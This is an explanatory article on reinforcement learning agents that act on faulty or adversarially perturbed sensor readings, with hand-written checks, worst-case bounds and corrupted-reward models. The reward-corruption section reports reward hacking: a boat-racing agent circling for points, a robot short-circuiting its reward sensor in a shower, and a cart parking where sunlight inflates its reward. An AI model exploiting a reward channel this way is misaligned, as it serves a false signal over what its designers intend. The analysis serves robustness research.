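# Reinforcement learning agents that act on corrupted observations, and hand-written checks for catching them

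## How a reinforcement learning agent observes and acts, and how its observations go wrong

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program, called an agent, learns to make decisions by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment, such as a game or a stretch of road, and receives a score, called the reward, after each action. Over many trials it adjusts its behaviour to collect more reward. Engineers have trained agents this way to fly drones and move robot arms. These agents depend on sensors, which sometimes fail. Even a well-trained agent will do the wrong thing if the readings it acts on are wrong, so engineers try to catch bad readings before they do harm.

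### The loop of observation and action

At each time step, the agent receives an observation and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a reward. The rule that turns observations into actions is called the policy. In most current systems the policy is a neural network, and training has usually ended by the time the agent is deployed. After training, the policy is a fixed function, so a given input always yields the same action, or the same probabilities over actions if the policy includes randomness.

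The agent tries to get a high return, the sum of the rewards over an episode, usually with later rewards discounted. The discounted return is r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where the discount factor γ lies between 0 and 1. With γ = 0.99, a penalty of 100 that arrives twenty steps after the next reward lowers the return by 100 × 0.99²⁰, or about 82. A Q-value is the expected return from taking a given action in a given state and following the policy from then on.

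A cart rolls towards a fixed obstacle at 10 m/s. Its brakes slow it by 5 m/s², so it stops in two seconds, over a distance of 10²/(2 × 5) = 10 m. A distance sensor on the front reports ten times a second, so the cart covers 1 m between readings. Its trained policy brakes at the first reading of 12 m or less. If the brakes act at once and the readings land on whole metres, the cart stops 2 m short of the obstacle. If the readings land between whole metres, the first one below 12 m may come when the cart is only a little over 11 m away, and it then stops just over 1 m short.

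The cart can also illustrate Q-values. If it is 10 m from the obstacle and still at full speed, braking now brings it to rest just as it touches the obstacle. Holding speed for one more step and then following the policy means braking from 9 m, and the cart hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 9), about 3.2 m/s. As long as the reward penalises hard collisions, holding speed has the lower Q-value, even though it delays braking by only a tenth of a second.

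### The true state and the chain that reports it

In the simplest textbook problems, the agent observes everything that matters. *Learning Tree-Based Models with Gradient Descent* (2026) gives the standard distinction between this case, where the observation is identical to the state, and the partially observable case, where the agent lacks full access to the state. Physical machines belong to the partially observable case. The cart's true state includes its actual distance to the obstacle, while its observation is the sensor reading. The policy depends only on this reading, which normally matches the actual distance.

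On a racing drone, observations go through many more steps before they reach the policy. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone with which a team from Delft won an autonomous racing competition in Abu Dhabi in April 2025 and beat three human world champions in a knockout. A single camera takes 90 images a second. A neural network marks the pixels that belong to the racing gates, another program finds the corners of each gate, and a geometric calculation uses the corners to work out the drone's position. A Kalman filter, which combines a prediction with new measurements and weights each by its uncertainty, merges this position with readings from the accelerometer and gyroscope. The policy, a small neural network, takes the resulting state estimate and sets the motor commands 500 times a second.

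This policy observes a short list of numbers, not the images themselves. It chooses five or six actions between one image and the next, with the inertial sensors supplying data in the meantime. An error at any step in producing the list reaches the policy as wrong numbers. Bahnam and colleagues acknowledge that their control network works as if the state estimate were perfect, which it never is.

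### How observations go wrong

The most familiar fault is random noise, which scatters readings around the true value, as when heat in a camera chip adds speckle to an image. If the errors are independent from one reading to the next, the mean of ten readings of an unchanging quantity scatters about 3.2 times less (√10) than a single reading. Many faults lack that independence. Nasvytis, Sandbrink and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Out-of-Distribution Detection for Reinforcement Learning*, give the example of dust or a smudge on a robot's lens, which makes a whole series of readings wrong in a systematic way. Averaging does not remove this kind of error.

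A sensor may also stop reporting, which is called dropout. The Delft drone's camera failed completely in mid-flight, and the drone crashed. *Tureis* (2026), a work on smart-home sensors, distinguishes sensors that shut down from sensors that keep running but produce incorrect data. Software can make the first kind of failure look like the second, because a program that needs a number has to substitute some value for the missing reading. If it substitutes zero for a dead distance sensor's reading, the result looks just like an obstacle at the bumper.

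A stuck sensor keeps sending readings, but their value doesn't change. *Enhancing Hardware Fault Tolerance in Machines with Reinforcement Learning Policy Gradient Algorithms* (2024) simulates a robot arm whose shoulder sensor reports −1.5 radians regardless of the shoulder's actual position. A single reading of −1.5 radians looks normal, so the fault is visible only over time, and only if the joint should be moving. *Tureis* defines the fault as a run of readings that stays constant for longer than expected, so someone still has to choose the expected duration.

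Bias is a constant offset. The Delft drone carried its camera on a flexible mount, and the angle between camera and body shifted after impacts and repairs. An error of 2 degrees, the size the team used to test its recalibration method, makes a gate 10 m away appear about 35 cm to one side of its real position. The gates had 1.5 m openings, so this error is almost half the distance from the center of the opening to its edge.

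Drift is an offset that grows over time. If a barometric altimeter is left at its morning setting while the aircraft sits on the ground near sea level, its reading will rise by about 8 m for each hectopascal that the air pressure falls. *A scalable algorithm for identifying multiple sensor faults using disentangled RNNs* (2019) suggests that calibration errors are probably the key source of many faults that appear as bias or drift. Fault names vary between papers. *Benchmarking Sensor-Fault Robustness in Forecasting* (2026) uses "drift" for a constant offset, whereas *Tureis* uses it for a deviation that develops gradually, so anyone comparing results has to check the definitions first.

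Delay is an unusual fault because each observation was correct when it was made. *Alpha* (2026), which tests robot arms controlled by language models, lists slow communication, dropped frames and lagging image processing among the causes of delay. If observations lag by half a second, an arm reaches for where a moving object was half a second ago.

Even when a sensor works perfectly, the perception software can misclassify an object, and a policy that takes object labels as input then receives a wrong observation. In *Model Assertions for Monitoring and Improving ML Models*, Kang, Raghavan and colleagues (2020) show three consecutive video frames of a car in which the detection software misses the car in the middle frame. They also point to autonomous vehicles that drove erratically because their software rapidly changed its classification of an object.

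These errors are accidental, but in a deliberate attack somebody chooses the error for its effect. Pintor, Demetrio and colleagues warn in *Detecting Attacks against Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies* that minimal changes to a driving agent's sensor readings can inhibit its braking or force it to keep changing lanes. In *Robust Deep Reinforcement Learning against Adversarial Perturbations on State Observations*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2020) modeled such attacks as a state-adversarial Markov decision process (SA-MDP), in which an adversary alters what the agent observes but not the true state.

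An agent's own actions can help corrupt its observations, as they did on the Delft drone. Hard thrust bent the drone's long camera cables until they touched other hardware, and the resulting interference corrupted between 8% and 75% of the images across ten recorded flights. Violent manoeuvres, together with vibration and noise, also drove the accelerometer to its limit of 16 g, beyond which its readings were sometimes extremely wrong. Both faults occurred in the fast sections of the track, where the drone could least tolerate them.

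### A false report and a changed world

A corrupted observation is an incorrect reading of a world that still behaves as it did in training. The world itself can also change. Suppose someone spills oil in front of the cart, reducing its maximum braking deceleration to 4 m/s², so that it needs 12.5 m to stop. The sensor is accurate, but the policy still brakes at 12 m, as it learned to, and the cart hits the obstacle at 2 m/s. A check that only tests whether the distance readings are correct would not catch this problem.

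Nasvytis and colleagues call these two situations sensory and semantic anomalies. A sensory anomaly changes the observations but not the dynamics of the environment, while a semantic anomaly changes the dynamics, for example by altering gravity. The distinction matters because the two need opposite responses. The system should stop relying on a faulty sensor, but if the floor has become slippery, the sensor is the best source of information about the problem, and discarding its readings makes things worse.

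It is hard to tell from the outcome whether an agent's sensors are faulty or the physical system has changed. In *Out-of-Distribution Dynamics Detection*, Danesh and Fern (2021) subjected trained agents to both problems, and both lowered the return. In a task where the agent balances a pole on a cart, the average return fell from 500 to between 424 and 448 under sensor faults, and to between 405 and 412 under simulated wind, altered gravity or changed parts. Utimula, Hayaschi and colleagues (2024), in *Using reinforcement learning to autonomously identify sources of error for agents*, similarly note that when one robot in a group malfunctions, it is difficult to tell from interacting with that robot alone whether a sensor or an actuator has failed.

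Some cases are hard to classify. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) counts a switch from day to night as a sensory shift and a change in tyre friction as a semantic one. A dark image of a dark road is accurate, though unfamiliar to a policy trained by day, and it leads to a corrupted observation only if the perception software misreads it. Unfamiliar and false observations overlap considerably, but a method that detects unfamiliar ones will also raise some alarms over correct readings.

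### What a hand-written check is

A hand-written check is a rule that a person codes to flag implausible observations. Someone who expects the cart to travel 1 m between readings might flag any reading more than 2 m below the previous one. This rule fits on one line and needs no training data because it relies on knowledge of how fast the cart can move. *Monitoring and Observability of Machine Learning Systems* (2025) found that working teams did much the same. They had no access to the ground truth, so they used their knowledge of the real process to write down valid ranges and expected behaviour. One practitioner treated a sudden jump in predictions as a clear sign of a problem in either the population or the model, the same ambiguity as in the oily floor example.

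Kang and colleagues call their checks model assertions, after the assertions that programmers put in ordinary code to catch impossible values. An assertion takes a model's inputs and outputs and returns a score, which is zero if it finds nothing to flag. One example is for a car with a camera and a lidar, a laser scanner that measures distance. Separate programs draw boxes around the objects that each sensor picks up, and the assertion counts the lidar boxes that no camera box overlaps. A positive count means that at least one of the two programs is wrong, but doesn't show which. Such checks can catch errors that a model makes with high confidence, which a monitor based on the model's own uncertainty would miss.

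Such checks are usually called ad hoc, and fairly so, because each tests for a single known implausibility, often one that has already caused a failure. The Delft team added theirs after crashes. When the measured acceleration differed from the value predicted by a model of the drone by more than a preset threshold, the Kalman filter used the prediction instead of the measurement. With the same policy, the drone crashed in two of four flights without the rule and in none of three with it. Seven flights are very few. If the two crashes had been distributed at random among them, there would have been a two-in-seven chance of both occurring in the four flights without the rule. The logs of the failed flights provide better evidence. When the team applied the corrected filter to them, its estimates followed the drone's actual path into the gate.

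A more systematic approach would start from a model of everything that can happen, including faults. In the ideal version, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024), an overview of the field, describes, the agent is given the probabilities of how the true state changes and of what the sensors report in each state. It uses Bayes' rule to update the probability of every possible true state after each observation, and the best policy chooses actions based on those probabilities. The overview describes this computation as "wildly intractable". Even with unlimited computing power, the engineer would need a probability for each way the sensor might fail, including ways nobody has thought of.

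A hand-written check uses none of that, so it can miss corrupted readings and flag correct ones. The cart's one-line rule would accept a reading frozen at 30 m, because a frozen reading never falls. It would also flag a correct reading if a person stepped out 5 m in front of the cart.

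## How a wrong observation becomes a wrong action and a lower return

A wrong observation lowers the return only if it changes the agent's action, and the size of the loss depends on the agent's true state at that moment. Many wrong observations have no effect. The harmful ones occur when the choice of action matters, or persist until it does.

### A biased sensor on the cart

Suppose the cart's distance sensor always reads 4 m too long. The policy still brakes at the first reading of 12 m or less, but the obstacle is then only 8 m away. The cart needs 10 m to stop, so it hits the obstacle at √(10² − 2 × 5 × 8) = √20, or about 4.5 m/s.

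The table shows the cart's last few readings before it brakes. The right-hand column gives the outcome if the sensor recovered immediately afterwards.

| True distance | Reading | Action | Outcome if all later readings are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 m | 16 m | hold speed | stops 1 m short |
| 11 m | 15 m | hold speed | stops just as it touches |
| 10 m | 14 m | hold speed | hits at 3.2 m/s |
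| 9 m | 13 m | hold speed | hits at 4.5 m/s |
| 8 m | 12 m | brake | hits at 4.5 m/s |

The policy makes four wrong decisions. The first two use up its safety margin, the third makes a collision unavoidable, and the fourth makes the collision faster. The cart moves from its true position whatever the sensor reports, so each wrong decision leaves less room for the next.

The 2 m margin absorbs any bias up to +2 m. For larger biases of b whole metres, up to 12, the impact speed is √(10(b − 2)). This speed rises steeply at first, so a bias of 3 m already causes a collision at 3.2 m/s. A bias of −4 m makes the cart stop 6 m short, which is a nuisance but not a crash. A sensor specification of "accurate to ±4 m" allows both errors without distinguishing between them.

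Many agents use a network to compute a Q-value for each action from the observation, then take the action with the highest Q-value. If a false observation shifts each Q-value by at most δ, it can change the agent's choice only if the gap between the best two is 2δ or less. Small shifts can therefore change only close decisions. If the Q-values for the correct observation are accurate, these changes lose little return, because the action taken is nearly as good as the best one.

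The cart's bias causes a wrong action in a different way. At a true distance of 10 m, braking is far better than holding speed. But a network that receives a reading of 14 m computes the Q-values for 14 m, where holding speed for one more step doesn't lower the return. A large error can therefore change the action even when the gap between Q-values at the true state is wide, because the network never evaluates that state.

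### Adding up the cost of wrong actions

The cost of a single wrong action is its advantage, A(s, a) = Q(s, a) − V(s), where V(s) is the return expected from state s if the agent follows its policy. The advantage is negative for an action worse than the policy's usual choice. Chen, Liu and Katz (2026), in *Beyond L∞-Norm Sets*, apply a standard identity to agents with false observations:

lost return = −1/(1 − γ) × the average of A(s, a)

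The average is over the states the misled agent visits and the actions it takes there. The total loss is the sum of the return lost through each wrong action.

We can check the identity on the cart, with no discounting and with a penalty equal to the square of the impact speed as the only reward. Holding speed at 12 m and at 11 m adds no penalty. Holding speed at 10 m raises the penalty from 0 to 10, and doing so at 9 m raises it from 10 to 20. The increases add up to 20, which is the square of the 4.5 m/s impact speed, allowing for rounding.

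The states in this average can be missing from ordinary logs. A cart with a working sensor is never 9 m from the obstacle at full speed, so its logs don't show how much a mistake there would lower the return. Chen and colleagues call the exact worst-case calculation generally intractable, partly because it requires knowing which states every possible misled agent would visit. They prove a limit on how far the visited states can shift, which grows with the policy's sensitivity to its input, the effect of actions on the next state, and the length of the horizon. However, the proof assumes that similar actions lead to similar next states, which they concede is often false in continuous control.

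The number of wrong actions is a poor guide to how much return is lost. In *Understanding Adversarial Attacks on Observations in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Qiaoben, Ying and colleagues (2021) construct a grid in which the route to the goal and the route to a trap pass through the same cell and leave it in the same direction. An attack that changes the agent's action in every cell makes it leave the shared cell in a different direction and miss the trap, so this attack does less damage than one that leaves its action in that cell unchanged. Similarly, a fault that reversed all the cart's decisions would make it brake as soon as it set off, and it would stop a long way from the obstacle. The 4 m bias leaves every decision beyond 12 m correct, so the cart gets close to the obstacle at full speed.

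The effect also depends on which part of the observation is wrong. Chen and colleagues took a trained policy for Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot, added a constant to one of its 11 observed quantities at a time, and averaged the total reward over 20 episodes.

| Constant added | Height | Torso angle | Torso angular velocity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,548 | 3,548 | 3,548 |
| 0.2 | 2,169 | 3,576 | 3,396 |
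| 0.3 | 1,501 | 3,469 | 1,627 |
| 0.4 | 1,094 | 3,584 | 415 |

The robot loses more than a third of its reward if its height reads 0.2 too high, but it still hops normally when its torso angle is wrong by 0.4 radians, about 23 degrees. Errors in angular velocity seem fairly harmless at 0.2, but at 0.4 they do more harm than errors in any of the other 10 quantities, so testing only one error size would have been misleading. These results come from one policy, and another policy trained on the same robot might be sensitive to errors in different quantities.

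### What memory does to a bad reading

The cart's policy has no memory, so the cart recovers from a single false reading as soon as the next correct one arrives. If the sensor reads 20 m too long just once, when the true distance is 12 m, the cart brakes at 11 m and still stops 1 m short.

*Certifying Lower Bounds for Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning under Adversarial State Perturbations* (2026) shows that if an adversary perturbs only the first state, the divergence between the trajectory distributions with and without the perturbation equals the divergence between the two distributions of the first observation. Everything after that observation follows the same rules in both cases, so the later terms cancel. If the perturbation changes the probabilities of the first observation by at most one percentage point, it can raise the probability of a later crash by at most one percentage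 point. The result is useful only if observations are partly random. With a noiseless sensor, the true and false readings always differ, so the divergence is as large as it can be.

Most real systems do have memory. The Delft drone's Kalman filter carries its estimate from one step to the next, and a recurrent network feeds some of its own numbers back in at the next step. Suppose the cart has a simple tracker that, at each step, subtracts 1 m from its last estimate and averages the result with the new reading. The single reading that is 20 m too long, again at a true distance of 12 m, now puts the estimate 10 m out. The next readings are correct, but the error only halves each time, to 5 m and then 2.5 m. At a true distance of 10 m the estimate is 12.5 m, so the cart holds its speed. It brakes at 9 m and hits the obstacle at 3.2 m/s, a collision that would not have happened without the tracker.

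The same tracker prevents other mistakes. If the sensor reads 3 m once while the obstacle is 30 m away, the cart without memory brakes unnecessarily, whereas the tracker's estimate falls only to 16.5 m and the cart keeps moving. The tracker reduces the error from a single bad reading but carries the remainder into later estimates. It doesn't help against a constant bias, because its error settles at the full 4 m.

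Testing can also make a policy look safer than it is under persistent errors. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) tests robot policies trained to copy demonstrations. The open-loop test measures how strongly a reading error changes the policy's output, but the robot doesn't act on that output. In the closed-loop test, the robot acts and the error persists. No policy kept its open-loop protection in closed loop, and the policy that had looked most robust was the most fragile.

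A policy that responds slowly to a wrong observation can look robust at first. Suppose a hypothetical robot arm covers a fifth of the remaining distance to its reported target at each step. If the reported target is off by 10 mm, the arm's first movement shifts by only 2 mm, but after 20 steps the arm is 9.9 mm from where it should be.

### When perception is confidently wrong

Planners for partially observable problems often keep a belief, a probability for every possible true state. *Perception-Based Beliefs for POMDPs with Visual Observations* (Schäfers, Krale and colleagues, 2026) describes a planner that builds its belief from camera images. An image classifier gives a probability for each state, and the planner multiplies it by the probability it predicted for that state from its previous belief and last action. The planner then rescales the products to sum to 1.

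Because the update multiplies odds, a confident classifier can change the car's belief a great deal. For example, a car that is 90% sure a traffic light is red has odds of 9 to 1 for red over green. If a noisy image makes the classifier report green with 99% confidence, the odds become 9 to 99, and the car is now 92% sure of green. If the light stays red and the next images each give red a probability of 80%, the odds move to 4 to 11 and then to 16 to 11, so the car needs two good images before it again considers red more likely. If the classifier had been only 60% confident of green, the belief in red would have fallen only to 86%.

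A classifier can be this confident about an image it can't read because it computes a raw score for each class and converts the scores into probabilities that sum to 1. A traffic light classifier has classes for red, yellow and green but none for "unreadable", so it has to divide the full 100% among the three colours even for an image of random dots. Schäfers and colleagues note that these probabilities reflect the classifier's training experience and not the true likelihoods. They also recalibrated their classifiers, but the traffic light classifier needed hardly any correction, and its good calibration on clean images did not carry over to noisy ones.

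The belief-based planner was tested on three tasks: a car at a crossing with a traffic light and a possible ambulance, a grid in which a photograph of a flower identifies each cell, and a slippery frozen lake. On clean images, it scored −3.57 at the crossing, compared with −3.32 for a planner given the light's true colour and −15.4 for one that did not use the camera. In the flower grid, it scored 56.6, compared with 45.1 for a similar planner that used only the latest classification. The classifier made more mistakes on flowers than on the other images, and keeping track of earlier classifications helped to correct them.

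The researchers then corrupted a growing share of the images. In one version, they turned random pixels black or white, adding enough noise to cut the classifier's accuracy to about 40%. In the other, they replaced the whole image with noise. In the flower grid and on the lake, the belief-based planners outperformed the planner that ignored the camera until almost every image was corrupted. At the crossing, they got worse more quickly because the classifier was often wrong and highly confident. Two competing methods based on deep Q-learning, which trains a network to estimate Q-values, sometimes did significantly worse than the planner that ignored the camera.

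An accuracy of 40% is also only slightly better than guessing among the three traffic light colours, which is right 33% of the time, so the noisy traffic light images contained almost no information. Guessing among 25 flowers is right only 4% of the time, so at 40% accuracy even the noisy flower images were worth using.

That difference helps explain why the obvious remedy, discarding a classification when the classifier is uncertain, had mixed results. Stricter limits on uncertainty helped at the crossing when noise was frequent, but on clean images they lowered the score there from −3.57 to −4.47. In the flower grid they made results worse because they discarded useful guesses.

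### The worst error of a given size

Zhang and colleagues let an adversary choose the observation errors to find the most damage that errors of a given size can do. Their SA-MDP adds a perturbation set B(s) to the usual description of a decision problem. B(s) contains the observations that the adversary may report when the true state is s. For a sensor accurate to ±4 m, B(10 m) contains every reading from 6 m to 14 m.

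For a fixed policy π, the value under the worst adversary satisfies

Ṽ(s) = min over ŝ in B(s) of Σₐ π(a|ŝ) Σₛ′ p(s′|s, a) [R(s, a, s′) + γṼ(s′)]

where p is the probability of the next state s′. The false observation ŝ appears only inside the policy, and the true state s appears everywhere else. Anyone who knows p and R can solve the equation by starting from a guess for Ṽ and applying the right-hand side to every state again and again. Each pass shrinks the largest error to at most γ times its previous size. For a fixed policy, then, finding the worst adversary is an ordinary decision problem in which the adversary's actions are the false observations.

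If the cart is penalized only for collisions, the most damaging attack that can change each reading by up to 4 m is to add 4 m to every reading. When the true distance is 8 m, every permitted reading is 12 m or less, which triggers the brakes, so no attack within this limit can delay braking any further. A sensor fault that adds a constant 4 m therefore does as much damage to this cart as any deliberate attack of the same size.

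Zhang and colleagues use a small example to show how badly a good policy can do. Three states form a circle, and in each the agent can stay or move to the next. It earns a reward of 1 for leaving state 1, or for staying in state 2 or state 3. With γ = 0.99, the best policy leaves state 1 and stays in states 2 and 3, which earns 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100 from any starting state.

Now suppose the adversary can report any state as any other. When the agent is in state 1, the adversary reports state 2, so the agent stays and earns nothing. When the agent is in state 2 or 3, the adversary reports state 1, so the agent moves on and earns nothing. The table shows the return of four policies under the worst adversary.

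| Policy | Start in state 1 | Start in state 2 | Start in state 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best policy without an adversary | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Stay or move at random | 50 | 50 | 50 |
| Always stay | 0 | 100 | 100 |
| Always move | 33.7 | 33.0 | 33.3 |

The random policy ignores its observations, so the adversary cannot affect how it chooses actions by corrupting them. No deterministic policy does as well as the random one from every starting state in this problem, whereas an ordinary decision problem always has a deterministic policy at least as good as any random one.

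The example also proves that a best memoryless policy, one that does at least as well as every other policy from every starting state, need not exist. To earn 100 from states 2 and 3, a policy would have to stay there whatever the adversary reported, including "state 1". But a policy that stays whenever it observes state 1 earns nothing if it starts in state 1 and the adversary reports the truth, while the random policy earns 50 from there. The example is extreme because the adversary can erase all information about the state. It shows that the problem can occur, but not how often it does on real machines.

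Memory does not fully solve the problem. *Epsilon-Nash Equilibria in History-Dependent SA-MDPs* (Kaplowitz, Bohnet Zurcher and colleagues, 2026) uses the same three states to prove that no policy with memory is best from every starting state either. An agent should move first if it starts in state 1 and stay if it starts in state 2, but the adversary can show it the same observation in both cases. An agent that knows its starting state avoids this difficulty. From state 1, it can move once and then stay forever, earning 100 without using any observations.

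Kaplowitz and colleagues show more generally that a best policy with memory exists once the probabilities of the starting states are fixed, and they give an algorithm that approximates it. Memory helps because some observations reveal what the next state will be. If the adversary can't disguise a certain state, and that state always leads to state 1, an agent that remembers just being there knows it is now in state 1, whatever it observes. However, the algorithm needs a lot of computation. Their largest tests include the Atari game Freeway, with a planning horizon of 12 steps.

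Another way to avoid the problem is to weaken the adversary. *Towards Optimal Adversarial Robust Reinforcement Learning with Infinity Measurement Error* (2025) permits only false observations that leave the optimal action unchanged, and *On the Tension Between Optimality and Adversarial Robustness in Policy Optimization* (2025) adopts the same restriction. An optimal policy then loses no return, because it takes the right action on every permitted observation. The earlier paper argues that the restriction makes a negligible difference in complex environments. In the cart example, however, a reading of 14 m when the true value is 10 m changes the optimal action, so the restriction excludes the errors that cause the crash.

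### A limit on the lost return

Zhang and colleagues also derive an upper bound on what the adversary can take away:

largest loss from any state ≤ α × largest D_TV(π(·|s), π(·|ŝ)), with α = 2[1 + γ/(1 − γ)²] × max|R|

D_TV is the total variation distance, from 0 to 1, between the policy's action probabilities for the true state s and for a false observation ŝ in B(s). For an agent that can only brake or hold speed, it is the difference in the probability of braking. The bound implies that a policy is safe if false observations hardly change its action probabilities. Zhang and colleagues use this to train more robust policies.

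The bound is rarely tight enough to be useful. With γ = 0.99 and rewards between −1 and 1, α is 2 × (1 + 0.99/0.0001) = 19,802. Returns then lie between −100 and 100, so the loss can never exceed 200, and the bound adds information only if the distance is below 200/19,802, or about 0.01. If a false reading changes the probability of braking from 0.60 to 0.55, the distance is 0.05 and the bound is about 990. For a deterministic policy like the cart's, the distance is 0 if the action stays the same and 1 if it changes, so the bound is either 0 or 19,802.

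α is large because the horizon is long. With γ = 0.99, roughly the next 100 steps matter. A wrong action can occur at any of them, and in the proof each one in effect lowers the reward by up to 2 at each of the 100 steps that follow, for a total of 2 × 100 × 100 = 20,000. This total is far too high when wrong actions are frequent, because it counts the same lost reward many times.

Andam, Bentahar and Hedabou (2026), in *A Unified and Constrained View of Regularization-Based Robust Reinforcement Learning*, found that the original proof omits a factor of 1/(1 − γ) from one term. The corrected constant is α = 2 × max|R|/(1 − γ)². With max|R| = 1, the correction hardly matters at γ = 0.99, where it raises α from 19,802 to 20,000, but at γ = 0.5 it raises α from 6 to 8.

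A more useful version of the bound replaces the largest distance with the average over the states that the undisturbed agent visits. Suppose false observations completely change the action in one of every 1,000 visited states, with visits weighted by discounting, and have no effect elsewhere. The bound on the expected loss is then 20 instead of 20,000.

Andam and colleagues also derive a bound from advantages. Its two parts are the average advantage lost through the wrong actions and a distance term whose constant is 2γ × max|A|/(1 − γ)². If no action changes the expected return by more than 0.1, this constant is 1,980, a tenth of the corrected α. But in a task where one action can turn the best possible return into the worst, max|A| could approach 200 and the constant 4 million. The new bound is therefore tighter where single actions matter little, but much looser in tasks like the cart's,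 where holding speed for one step too many causes a crash.

In *Pruning Cannot Hurt Robustness*, Pedley, Etheridge and colleagues (2025) rewrite the original bound in terms an engineer can compute from the network's weights. For a policy that chooses among discrete actions, the loss is at most α × L × ε/4, where ε is the size of the observation error and L limits how fast the network's outputs can change with its inputs. With α = 19,802, the bound falls below 200 only if L × ε is less than about 0.04. For an error of 0.05, L would have to be below 0.8. Pedley and colleagues accept that the bound can be loose. The title refers to pruning, which sets weights to zero. This never raises L, so it never raises the bound, but the actual loss can still go up.

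Chen and colleagues start from the loss a user will accept and estimate how far off each observed quantity can be in each state before the policy loses more than that. A robot about to fall tolerates less error than one standing firmly, so the permitted error changes as the robot moves. To make the estimate computable, they average over the states that the undisturbed policy visits and add a penalty for false observations that change the policy's actions a lot. They have to tune the penalty's weight separately for each robot and each training method.

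## When the faulty sensor supplies the reward

The agents in the previous section had finished training, so a wrong reading could mislead them but not change their policy. An agent in training also needs a reward, which a sensor or a program often has to supply on a physical machine. An error in that reward changes the policy the agent learns.

Suppose the cart is learning to park just short of the obstacle. Its distance reading determines its reward at each time step, which ranges from 0 to 1, and parking properly earns 0.9 per step. At one spot far from the obstacle, sunlight floods the sensor and the cart receives a reward of 1 for each step it stands there. With γ = 0.99, standing there indefinitely has an observed return of 1/(1 − 0.99) = 100, compared with 90 for parking properly. A cart with a fixed policy might roll through that spot and lose nothing, but a cart that discovers it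 during training will learn to drive there and stay.

The sensor is wrong at only one spot, so it would look accurate in a survey of the whole floor. But training leads the agent towards high readings, including mistaken ones, so a rare error can dominate its behaviour. Readings that are too low usually do less harm, because the agent avoids those states and misses only the reward it could have got there. Repairing the sensor after training doesn't help, because the finished policy no longer uses the reward.

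### The corrupt reward process

Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017), in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*, modelled this problem as a corrupt reward Markov decision process (CRMDP). It has the usual states, actions and transition probabilities, but two rewards. The true reward Ṙ(s) is what the designers intend state s to be worth. A corruption function C turns it into the observed reward, which is all the agent receives:

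R̂(s) = C_s(Ṙ(s))

All rewards lie between 0 and 1. Where the sensor works, C_s leaves the reward unchanged. In one example, a household robot finds that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor, so C_s returns 1 there whatever the true reward is. The agent always knows which state it is in. In the SA-MDP, by contrast, the adversary falsifies the state but not the reward.

Regret, the measure of failure, is the true reward that the best policy would have collected minus the true reward that the agent collected. The model also covers badly specified rewards. For example, Dario Amodei and Jack Clark trained an agent on a boat-racing game in 2016, and it learned to circle in a lagoon, hitting the same targets repeatedly. It scored about 20% more than a winning strategy but lost every race.

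### Why more experience does not help

*Easy to Catch a Liar, Hard to Clear an Honest One* (Nik Khah, 2026) illustrates the difficulty with a small example. One of two buttons pays a point, and a scorekeeper reports what each press paid. After four rounds, the reports reverse. Either the buttons have swapped or the scorekeeper has started reporting the opposite of every result, and both explanations predict the same reports in every later round.

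Everitt and colleagues formalize this as a no-free-lunch theorem. For any true reward Ṙ and corruption function C, there is a mirror world where the true reward is 1 − Ṙ(s) and the corruption function maps a true reward x to C_s(1 − x), which undoes the reversal. The observed rewards are the same in both worlds, so an agent behaves identically in both. If it collects a true reward of G over t steps in the first world, it collects t − G in the mirror world.

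Let M and m be the most and the least that any policy can collect in the first world. The most that any policy can collect in the mirror world is then t − m. The agent's regret is M − G in the first world and (t − m) − (t − G) = G − m in the mirror world. The two regrets add up to M − m, so one of them is at least (M − m)/2. If the best policy collects 90 over 100 steps and the worst collects 10, no agent can guarantee a regret below 40.

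If every reward function and every corruption function is possible, the worst-case regret of any agent is at least half that of the worst agent. The premise is extreme, because it treats a world where every reward is inverted the same as one with a single faulty sensor. But assuming that only a few states are corrupt isn't enough by itself to solve the problem. Everitt and colleagues construct a class of problems with at most two corrupt states and plenty of high rewards, in which an agent that maximises observed reward can still lose 1 − 1/n per step, where n is the number of states that might be corrupt. For n = 100, that is 0.99 out of a possible 1.

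More surprisingly, the same is true of a Bayesian agent that treats the observed reward only as evidence about the true one. After exploring every state, it still has to settle on the one it considers best, and its data cannot rule out that this state is corrupt.

### Checking a state from elsewhere

In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent learns a state's reward only by being in that state, so it has no other reading to check a false one against. The first remedy is to give the agent information about the rewards of states it is not in. For example, the robot could ask a person in the kitchen how much reward it should get for standing in the shower.

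Suppose at most q states corrupt the information that the agent receives there. The agent can still learn every true reward if it can assess each state either from a state known to be safe or from more than 2q different states. With one corrupt state, three states are enough, because at most one of the three reports is false and the agent can rely on the two that agree. The Bayesian agent's average regret per step then approaches zero over time.

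The vote works only if the error depends on where the agent is when it receives the report. If the person in the kitchen is wrong about showers, asking them again from the hallway will get the same wrong answer.

The agent must also interpret the extra data correctly. Nik Khah gave language models the log of the button game and one independently verified result, which together were enough to determine whether the scorekeeper was honest. Qwen2.5-72B identified every lying scorekeeper, but when nothing had changed and the scorekeeper was honest, it called the scorekeeper a liar 38% of the time. The 2024 model had to answer with a single letter, without written reasoning, so the figure may not apply to current systems.

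### Choosing at random among high-reward states

Everitt and colleagues' second remedy, a quantilising agent, needs no extra data. They take the idea from Jessica Taylor. The agent first visits every state and lists those whose observed reward is at least some threshold δ. It then picks one of these uniformly at random and stays there. A corrupt state may be on the list, but its inflated reward doesn't make it more likely to be picked than the other states listed.

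Their simplest bound rests on four assumptions:

- At most q states are corrupt.
- The agent can get from any state to any other in a finite expected time.
- Every state has an action that keeps the agent there.
- High rewards are common: for every δ, at most a fraction δ of the states has a true reward below δ.

If the threshold is δ = 1 − √(q/|S|), where |S| is the number of states, the long-run regret per step is at most

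1 − (1 − √(q/|S|))²

With 100 states, one of them corrupt, √(1/100) = 0.1, so the threshold is 0.9 and the bound is 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. The fourth assumption implies that at least ten states are worth 0.9 or more. In the proof's worst case, the list has ten states, of which one is corrupt and worth nothing and the other nine are worth exactly 0.9. The agent's expected reward is 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81 per step, which is 0.19 below the maximum. With two corrupt states the bound rises to about 0.26, still far below 0.99.

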